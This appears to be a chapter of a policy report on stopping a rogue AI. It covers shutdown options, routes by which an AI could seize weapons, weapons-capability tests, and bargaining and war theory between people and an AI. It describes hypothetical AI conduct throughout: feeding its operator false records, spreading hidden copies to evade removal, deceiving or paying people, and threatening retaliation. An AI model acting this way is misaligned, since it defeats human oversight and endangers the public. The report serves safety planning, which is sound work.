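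If shutting down one data centre were not enough, defenders might have to shut down many, because an AI that had spread beyond one site would probably have spread to more than two or three. Even a large shutdown could fail if the AI also ran on household devices.

For choosing among the classes, Gruetzemacher suggests using a shutdown once the AI does about as much damage as the shutdown would. This fits the earlier comparison only if the shutdown is sure to work. If it has an even chance of working, success would have to prevent twice as much damage as the shutdown causes.

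In the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a data centre quickly, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The paper places this measure last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. People would first monitor the AI, then cut its network access and cancel its credentials, then have the developer shut down the model, then have the data centre's operator shut down the building. If none of this worked, authorities could force other companies to cut the building's network connections, and then cut it off from the grid.

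Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which most of this ladder could fail. A medium-sized company licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The company sees nothing wrong, because the agent gives it false records. The developer has no control over the altered model or the hardware. Nobody can cancel all of the agent's access, because it has created accounts and nobody has a complete list of them.

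A court could order the data centre to stop, but this would take time. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the agent might copy itself elsewhere before anyone carried out the order. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the data centre at once either, since back-up power kept data centres running when they lost grid power in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly set the law aside in an emergency that threatened civilisation. The legal delay therefore matters most in less extreme cases, where stopping a single site might be enough.

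*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* similarly argues that control over electricity is most useful against AI that depends on large, visible, concentrated sites. Using it against a small model spread across television boxes would mean cutting power to the homes they are in.

A shutdown could also target the hardware that a rogue AI needs most. If authorities withheld the chip licences described earlier, hospitals and banks could keep working on ordinary computers, unless they had come to rely on AI services that used the licensed chips. Authorities could instead shut down one region at a time. Neighbouring regions could send food and equipment while engineers cleaned the region's computers, but it would have to stay disconnected until its neighbours' computers were clean too, because the AI could otherwise spread back from them.

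### Preparing for a shutdown

Preparation can make a shutdown faster, less harmful or both. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as when AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to follow. These would resemble the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse, or the systems that stop a nuclear reactor when readings exceed safe limits. They would be fairly cheap to introduce and quick to reset. If an AI deliberately resisted, senior officials would instead need to authorise each step and keep it in place until they had confirmed that the AI was gone. Automatic triggers are generally a bad idea for the most severe shutdowns, because a false alarm could kill many people.

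In Vermeer's study, one government had to act alone and at once. Planning with other countries would ease that problem. If governments had agreed in advance on what evidence would justify a shutdown, who would give the order and how they would verify it, each could disconnect its own networks and data centres. They could also rehearse the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

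The harm from a shutdown depends heavily on how well people can manage without the systems that stop. Gruetzemacher prioritizes supplies of food and medicine and spare capacity in power systems. Storing years' worth of food would be very expensive. It would be more affordable to store a few months' supply, along with the tools and instructions farmers would need to work without industry. Hospitals could keep paper copies of essential records, and water companies could make sure staff still knew how to work pumps by hand.

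Some places would withstand a shutdown better than others. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on what helps societies survive global catastrophes. The most common factors included self-sufficiency, especially in food, good government, and systems without a single point of failure. No country was resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Even Australia, which did well across the widest range, would need trade and international cooperation. A shutdown that spared some ports and communications could therefore do much less harm than one that cut off everything.

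Another possibility is to protect equipment. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that hardening power grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion worldwide. The US figure is about four times what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies in a few days. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. Hardening would help if the AI attacked the grid or if another country set off a pulse, but it would make little difference to a planned power cut, in which operators switch off equipment that still works. Hardening would also make a pulse attack less effective against the AI, which uses the same grid.

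Shutting down AI is probably becoming more disruptive. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. If a power company used AI to balance supply and demand, it could not safely stop the AI unless staff or simpler software could take over. The company has a reason to drop that backup, since it costs money every year and may never be needed.

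Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and that this might deter an AI from trying to take control. The first claim is more convincing, because a government that expected manageable harm would have less reason to hesitate. Deterrence works only if the AI compares its chances and prefers to wait, and an AI that expected a newer model to replace it might act anyway. Preparation could also make an AI spread its back-ups earlier, while people still thought they had it under control.

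A system for rapid shutdown is also dangerous, because hackers, a hostile government or the AI could trigger it to cause damage. Requiring several officials in different places to turn physical keys would make this harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. Speed probably matters more for a local circuit breaker, since people can quickly reverse a mistake. Some delay is safer for a national power cut, because a false alarm could do as much harm as the AI.

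## How a misaligned AI could gain control of powerful weapons

A misaligned AI with powerful weapons could make removing it too destructive to be worthwhile, even if it had only a few running copies and everyone knew where they were, because defenders would have to account for the damage from its retaliation. To pose this threat, the AI would need to keep control of its weapons while people tried to take them back, which is harder than causing someone to use a weapon once. The AI might use a false alarm to trick a government into firing a missile, but the government would still control its other missiles.

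### Four routes

**Armed forces hand over decisions.** Armed forces buy an AI system, connect it to weapons and let it plan operations or choose targets. After a while, they may stop checking its advice. The AI only has to perform well enough to keep their trust.

The US government wants its military to adopt AI quickly. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

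An autonomous weapon does not need a general-purpose AI. On some Ukrainian attack drones, a person picks the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. Software that does only this does no planning beyond that task. The danger is greater if a general-purpose model directs many weapons at once or selects the information commanders act on. Armed forces can prevent this when they buy a system, test it, and decide what to connect it to. They can also take control back if the weapons have manual controls that bypass the AI and staff still know how to use them.

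**The AI breaks into military or infrastructure systems.** It would have to find a way in, gain the authority to give commands, and keep its access after people noticed. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into an outside company without being told to, but a nuclear command system should be much better protected. Bengio and colleagues report that government-linked groups already use AI tools to help with their cyber operations.

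An AI could do much of this without human help. But it would need an insider if a network has no outside connection or a weapon needs someone to turn a key. Operators can also regain control of many systems by hand. In a RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Engineers could disconnect a water pump and work it manually, so the AI might not keep control of the pump for long unless it could keep them out of the building.

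**The AI obtains new weapons.** It would need materials, equipment, a place to work, and people or capable robots to do the work. The people might not know what they were helping to make, since a supplier or contract laboratory may see only one part of a project. Suppliers could stop the AI by verifying their customers' identities and questioning unusual orders, laboratories could refuse work they did not understand, and banks could block payments. Robots would remove some of these checks, but the AI would at first have to get them from people.

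**The AI persuades, pays or deceives people who hold weapons.** This way, it doesn't need access to the weapons itself. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another fake convinced some people that President Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Armed forces can guard against false orders by confirming every order through a separate channel and requiring more than one person to act.

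An AI that deceived people into firing a weapon could probably do so only once, because they would soon learn the truth. People who knowingly took its side could give it lasting control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI could make one part of the population kill another, or have a small group build weapons for a bogus reason, and could take as long as it liked. History has many examples of people obeying such orders. But the argument starts with an AI that already rules, so it does not explain how the AI would get its first obedient soldiers.

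Plans that rely on many people are easier to expose. Suppose a secret plan involves ten people, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The plan has about a 35% chance of staying secret. If the AI could make five separate attempts, the chance that at least one would stay secret is about 88%. But if the first exposure made everyone more alert, so that each person had a 30% chance of exposing a later plan, that plan would have less than a 3% chance of staying secret. Reporting failed attempts quickly is therefore important. This protection is missing when armed forces hand over decisions openly and lawfully, because there is no plot to expose.

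### Which weapons would be useful to an AI

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases that heat the planet. The researchers concluded that to do this, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

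An AI that only wanted to avoid removal would need a weapon harmful enough that people preferred to leave the AI alone. It would not have to aim at extinction or outlive humanity, so doubts about extinction are not a reason to dismiss this danger. An AI that relied on people for electricity and spare parts would still have a reason for restraint, because killing them would harm it.

Nuclear, biological, cyber and drone weapons differ in how easily an AI could use them and in what it would lose by doing so. These are rough judgements about present conditions.

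| Weapon | Could an AI use it? | Could it make a credible threat? | Would use harm its own infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Only through armed forces or very weak safeguards | Yes, if it could show that it controlled the launch | Severely |
| Biological | Only with skilled helpers or capable robots | Possibly, but possession would be hard to prove | Indirectly, through the loss of maintainers |
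| Cyber | Yes, often without helpers | Yes, until defenders closed its access | It depends on the target |
| Drones | Yes, once people or robots had prepared them | Yes, over a limited area | Usually very little |

**Nuclear weapons.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could include AI in its nuclear decision-making. An AI could deceive leaders with political messages or false technical data. Or an AI could take control without permission, in a future where safeguards were weak. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction.

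In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. But a few warheads aimed at a country's cities might be enough to stop its government from trying to remove the AI.

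AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. This is persuasive about formal authority, but an AI that analysed warnings of an attack could sway the decision without any authority to launch. Armed forces cannot fully test for this influence in advance. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis.

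Nuclear war would also be a disaster for most AI systems, because it would destroy power stations, factories and networks they need. Electromagnetic pulses could cause blackouts over a wider area. An AI might still use nuclear weapons if it expected people to remove it anyway, but it would have little chance of running for long afterwards.

**Biological weapons.** The RAND researchers could not determine whether a pandemic started by an AI was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. To cause extinction, the AI would have to obtain, produce and spread a pathogen, and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

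A pathogen would not damage data centres, but it would sicken the people who run them. If enough people died, the researchers write, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A less deadly disease would leave more maintainers alive, but the AI could not be sure how far the disease would spread. The AI would also struggle to prove it had the weapon without giving investigators clues about its helpers. More capable robots would change this assessment more than any other on the list, because they could replace both the laboratory workers and the maintainers.

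**Cyber weapons** are the only weapons an AI could make, keep and use entirely on computers. The AI could also choose its targets, for example by disabling banks while sparing the power stations that supply its own hardware. Attacking the electricity grid would be more dangerous for people but also riskier for the AI, because even data centres with their own generators would eventually need fuel and repairs.

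An AI could prove that it had access to a system by causing a short outage, but defenders would then know where to look. They could disconnect the system or repair the weakness, so the AI would need access to many systems, or a steady supply of new weaknesses, to keep up the threat.

**Drones.** An AI could fly a drone through software, but someone has to build it, charge it, arm it and place it where it can take off. Drones can strike precisely enough to avoid the AI's own hardware, and an AI could easily demonstrate them. They are less suited to threatening a whole country, because each has a limited range and the supply runs out. That could change if an AI gained control of a large military fleet, or of a factory with its own suppliers and transport. Even then, defenders might be able to cut off deliveries of parts to the factory.

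### What the tests of weapons skills measure

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested AI models on skills that armed forces use to find people and guide weapons. In one test, models had to use only the image to work out where each of 6,000 photographs was taken. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres. The best human players of a similar game, which used different pictures, had a median error of 151 kilometres.

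Locating people from their writing was harder. The researchers gave six models a week of old social media posts from each of 1,697 users. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them within a kilometre of home, usually because the user had mentioned a street, a venue or a university building. The researchers attributed 23 of the 135 mostly to luck.

Models also wrote flight software for a simulated drone and revised it after each attempt. Claude Opus 5 did best, hitting a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of flights and a moving one on 47%. When the vehicle's colours blended into the background, Opus 5's success rate fell to 8%, and no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged or trying to escape. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of flights and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1.6%.

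Some defences still worked well. When the simulated satellite navigation signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights. All models did badly when the signal was subtly false.

Anthropic acknowledges that simulations cannot replace tests with real hardware. The simulated world was simpler than a battlefield, which made some tasks easier. But the models had no internet access in the drone tests and no human partner, so the researchers consider the results a minimum. They did not measure how much the models would help a real user, and they expect shortages of materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important limit for now. The company also reports that people have misused its models for surveillance and drone development.

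*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models. Both groups could use the rest of the internet. They had eight weeks to complete the tasks, which together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they received no human guidance except safety training.

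The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters. The AI group did, however, get further on most intermediate steps. The models often gave wrong answers on one design task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

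Bengio and colleagues note that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The trial's findings do not necessarily conflict with this caution, because a model can know a lot of biology and still fail to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is even weaker evidence about what an AI could do with trained scientists, who would not have the same trouble with laboratory work.

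*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on catastrophic threats, treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. It is based on workshops with more than 300 people. AI may increase all three factors by giving attackers new abilities, making systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to respond. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high. The federation uses the formula to organise its analysis and does not claim to have measured these increases.

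Its analysts also consider AI systems that are themselves threats. Threat and vulnerability then begin to merge, because poor oversight could turn a powerful AI into a threat. This argument describes the danger clearly, but only as something that could happen.

None of this work tested an AI that had its own weapons. In the drone tests, people would still have had to supply and launch a real drone. In the biology trial, people did all the laboratory work and could stop whenever they wanted. To gain control of a weapon, an AI would have to combine such skills with finding materials, recruiting helpers, hiding its purpose and keeping control once someone objected. No public test appears to cover that whole process. The measured skills still matter because each one reduces an AI's need for human experts.

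### Rules on human control

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gives both militaries a useful public standard, but it is not a treaty, set up no inspections and did not include the other seven nuclear-armed countries. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could keep its promise while relying on AI to detect attacks, summarise intelligence and recommend a response.

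US military rules leave a similar gap for other weapons. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer could claim to have exercised judgment either by approving each target or by approving a whole operation in advance.

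In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to record how the system selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help people learn from an AI's failed attempts. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include a separate bill's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets.

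The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigns the checks on them to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If that office lacked the staff to test manual controls properly, the military might not find out that the controls did not work until it needed them.

International rules are further behind. In November 2025, a UN committee voted 156 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* resolution called on countries to work towards completing the elements of an agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a definition of such weapons in September 2026.

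At a conference in Geneva that November, countries failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Every country had to consent, and the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate for talks on binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

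The United States has also shifted its position on military AI more broadly. It supported a UN resolution in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

A treaty would bind governments, but a rogue AI would have no reason to obey it. The treaty would protect against such an AI by making armed forces build and keep safeguards, such as manual controls, separate communication channels and weapons that cannot fire without a person. An AI could still gain its first weapons in a country that refused to install these safeguards.

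Military rules would also do little to stop an AI that ordered parts from a private workshop or paid an armed group. Stopping it would depend more on suppliers, banks and AI companies. After finding misuse of its models, Anthropic added filters that detect and block requests related to weapons development. The filters cover only its own service, and Anthropic expects them to make mistakes.

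## How armed resistance could turn removal into war

An AI that controls weapons could deter people from removing it, much as a nuclear-armed country deters invasion. This works if the AI can do great harm, people believe it would do so if they tried to remove it, and they decide that leaving it in place is better than taking the risk. The AI would use the weapons only if deterrence failed.

### Adding retaliation to the comparison

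In the comparison used so far, an attempt at removal is worthwhile if q × L is greater than C, where q is the chance of success, L the loss if the AI stays, and C the removal cost. To include retaliation, let s be the chance that the attempt provokes it and H the harm it would do. The attempt is then worthwhile only if

q × L > C + s × H.

If L is 100, q is 0.5 and C is 30, the attempt avoids an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 30, so people should make it. If there is also a 0.4 chance that the AI retaliates, at a further cost of 60, the expected cost rises by 24 to 54. The attempt is then no longer worth making, even though it is as likely to succeed as before.

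People have to act on their estimates of s and H, which may be wrong. An AI could deter them with a weapon it didn't have if they believed it existed. A real weapon kept secret would deter no one, but revealing it might help people disable it.

The AI also has to convince people that they will be safer if they leave it alone. Suppose that leaving it alone carries a 0.3 chance that it uses the weapon anyway, on top of the loss of 100. An attempt at removal then raises the chance of an attack only from 0.3 to 0.4, which adds 6 to the expected harm of the attempt instead of 24. The total is 36, so the attempt is worthwhile again.

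Modest defences can also reverse the decision. If disconnecting some of the weapons beforehand lowered s from 0.4 to 0.3, the losses from the attempt would be 48, slightly less than the gain of 50. Moving people away from likely targets would have the same effect if it reduced the harm of retaliation from 60 to 45.

The people who order a removal may not be the ones who suffer the retaliation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while most of the risk falls on other people. A company might therefore attempt a removal that is worthwhile for itself but not for the public.

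### Why the two sides might fight

A war over removal would harm both sides, so both could gain from a settlement. For example, people might agree to leave the AI running if it gave up its weapons and kept to a fixed amount of compute. Wars between countries raise the same question of why the sides fight instead of settling. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a good explanation must show why the two sides could not find an agreement they both preferred, as well as why each expected to gain by fighting. This approach has become so influential that Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe war as a failure of bargaining.

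The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the theory to AI. Two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a share d of them, and the winner takes the rest. A side that has a chance p of winning therefore expects to get

p × (1 − d)

from a war. If each side has an even chance and war destroys 20% of the resources, each expects 0.4. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

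If the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no division that both prefer to war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and people think they have a 60% chance. If the whole is worth 1, the AI expects 0.56 from war and people expect 0.48. Together they would need at least 1.04 to settle, but there is only 1 to divide.

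They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each side has a reason to hide its weaknesses or exaggerate its strength. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, and one historian he quotes suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have been the reason. Similarly, an AI would have reason to hide its access to weapons, and people would have reason to hide how they planned to remove it.

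Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between people and AI. There are no past wars between them to learn from, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so see no need to bargain with it.

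Even if both sides agreed about who would win, each might expect the other to break a settlement. No court could enforce an agreement to leave each other alone, because the side that broke it might destroy the other. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher is better.

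| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This result depends on a surprise attack bringing a large gain. If people expected devastating retaliation even after a surprise attack, they would have a reason to hold back, which is how deterrence prevents war.

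A settlement is even harder to keep if one side is becoming more powerful. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year for two years. People have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year. War permanently destroys 20% of the resources, and the winner keeps the rest. By fighting now, people can expect 0.64 a year, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, the AI could give them everything this year, worth 1, but next year it would need to offer only the 0.24 they could then expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.24, so people do better by fighting now. The AI could promise them a larger share next year, but they could not make it keep the promise.

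Fearon attributes such preventive wars to the lack of a binding promise, not to the growth of power itself. Goldstein thinks AI makes the problem worse because its abilities could grow suddenly, through larger training runs or AI systems improving other AI systems. If power shifts slowly, the two sides may be able to adjust their agreement as they go.

Some settlements would shift the balance of power. If an AI accepted an off-switch, whoever controlled the switch could shut it down, and if people agreed to stop searching for copies, the AI could spread. Even a dispute over whether an AI may exist could be settled by letting it keep a few copies or by drawing lots, as Fearon notes of disputes in general. Drawing lots would work only if the loser accepted the result, which is why Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible disputes are problems of commitment.

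Once fighting started, it could be hard to limit. Countries at war sometimes observe limits without negotiating them, such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. Goldstein notes that such limits usually depend on both sides having something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. One suggestion, adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city with a group of the AI's computers. The AI would then know what it would lose by attacking each city, but this would work only if people knew where its computers were.

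### Giving an AI a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could then, for example, trade computing time for an AI's work, and courts could enforce each small bargain. Over time, continued trade might be worth more to each side than defeating the other. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so a court could punish it.

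They are more doubtful about giving an AI only the right not to be switched off. People give something up each time they respect this right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually. A promise to keep trading is more believable because trade benefits both sides.

The proposal might help before an AI escapes, but it would help less once the AI had spread and armed itself. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights would make people less safe. A rogue AI with hidden copies would already have copied itself and concealed its activities. To join the arrangement, it would have to reveal its copies and give up much of its protection without knowing whether people would honor the agreement.

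### Can people bargain with an AI?

Bargaining theory treats each side as a single party that knows what it wants, but an AI with thousands of running copies may not be one. If people reached a settlement with some copies, the others might ignore it. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI systems as one player as reasonable if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate. It is less reasonable if the copies have changed or lost contact with one another. Goldstein argues that the theory applies to any group of AI systems that can wage a large and sustained conflict, however it is organised. But such a group may still be unable to make all its members stop fighting.

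An AI may also want something that no settlement could provide. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so property or a share of the world's computing would have been useful to them only if it had helped them pass.

Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument by the two sides' relative power. It excludes AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs vastly more powerful than people, because in both cases the stronger side has no need to bargain. In an article published the month before the Hugging Face attack, they classed existing systems as ones people can control. The attack does not contradict this, since the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. The theory therefore describes a possible future conflict, without an estimate of how likely it is.

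People, too, would have to agree among themselves on who had attacked them, whether to fight back and what to offer, and they could end up fighting one another.

### An attack by an unknown enemy

Smith and colleagues studied the first of these problems in Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise mentioned earlier. The exercise began in spring 2025, and they reported on it that October. Each of the four runs lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior US security officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

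The exercise was set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants first learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries had suffered similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

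The participants' plans depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, especially around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time.

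An AI could make its retaliation look like another country's attack, which could turn two governments against each other just when they needed to cooperate. But the disguise would weaken deterrence, because people would not know they were being punished for trying to remove the AI. It would be more useful for disrupting a removal already under way.

Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to better protect essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They feared further attacks, so they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

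In every run, participants wanted to counterattack once they knew that AI agents were responsible, but they did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, and a private channel to China that the two governments had set up in advance.

They lacked much of what they needed to carry out these plans. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only those. They had no quick way to analyse the AI and no detailed response plan, and the AI may have compromised all their communications. It never communicated with them, so they had to guess what it wanted. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

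In two of the runs, participants discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should join in. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others warned that this could wreck equipment needed for the response and make the damage worse.

The exercise is useful evidence of how experienced officials might reason with little information, but RAND's researchers had decided in advance what the AI could do. The AI made no threats or demands, so the exercise did not test whether an AI could deter a government. Participants wanted to fight back against an AI that had already attacked. They might have been more cautious if it had offered to stop in exchange for being left alone.

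### Strikes on another country's data centres

A government could also attack the country where a rogue AI is running. In the earlier example of ten countries, the host refuses to remove the AI because removal would cost it 30 and prevent an expected loss of only 5. Removal would also spare the other nine a combined expected loss of 45, so they could instead pay the host between 25 and 45, and all ten countries would be better off.

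That deal could fail for the same reasons as other bargains. The host might doubt that the others would pay once it had shut down its data centres, and the others might doubt that the host had deleted the AI. If negotiations failed, some of the nine might consider bombing the data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. No country would try to gain a decisive advantage by building a far more powerful AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The rivals would have reason to act whether or not the country could control its AI, since the country could use a controlled AI against them and an uncontrolled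 one would endanger everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in roughly this position, but acknowledge that keeping it stable may take care. They recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but it is much harder to tell when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance. A government might strike too early because of faulty intelligence, or too late because the dangerous work looked routine. It might also hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival might count on that. If the rival expected a strike, it could spread its AI across many hidden sites, which would make a later loss of control harder to reverse.

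Rivals may also feel pressure to act before any country builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that the risk of pre-emptive war before then is significant. A country that expected to be powerless afterwards would have little reason to trust promises made now. Sabotage might delay a dangerous project, but the expectation of sabotage could start the war that sabotage was meant to prevent.

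Sabotage is a poor way to remove an AI that has already escaped, whatever its value before then. Bombing one country's data centres would not stop copies elsewhere, and the country might retaliate even if the AI could not. An attack with nuclear electromagnetic pulses could also start a nuclear war, as described earlier.

### People who side with the AI

Some people might defend a rogue AI because they depended on it, took its money or believed in its aims. Others might be more afraid of a war than of the AI. A government might also protect the AI if its rivals suffered more from the AI than it did, or if it hoped to use the AI against them.

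Human allies of the AI would make removal worse in almost every respect. They could hide copies of it, which would lower q. Stopping them might mean arresting or fighting them, which would raise C. They could also carry out the AI's threats after its last running copy had stopped, which would raise s.

Goldstein considers the danger of civil war, especially in countries with weak governments, and suggests that an AI victory there could lead to a state run by AI. Other governments could promise to intervene, which might deter an uprising, but if one happened anyway, keeping that promise would mean invading the country. Goldstein also warns that leaders might use AI as a scapegoat for economic problems and start a conflict to distract the public. In that case, people could end up fighting a war over removal even though leaving the AI in place would have harmed them less.

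If an AI relied on human allies, governments could try to win them over by offering an amnesty, replacing the services they depended on, or paying them more than the AI did. Negotiators understand people's motives far better than an AI's, so they might be able to settle with the allies even if they could not settle with the AI. This would be much harder if the ally were a nuclear-armed government.

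### Would the AI carry out its threat?

An AI that needed human industry would probably hold back, or attack only what it could do without, as long as it expected to survive an attempt to remove it. According to Salib and Goldstein, an AI could ignore the losses from war only if it had cheap weapons that devastated humanity but left the world's resources intact. The weapons would also have to work too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite. Only an extremely powerful AI could have such weapons.

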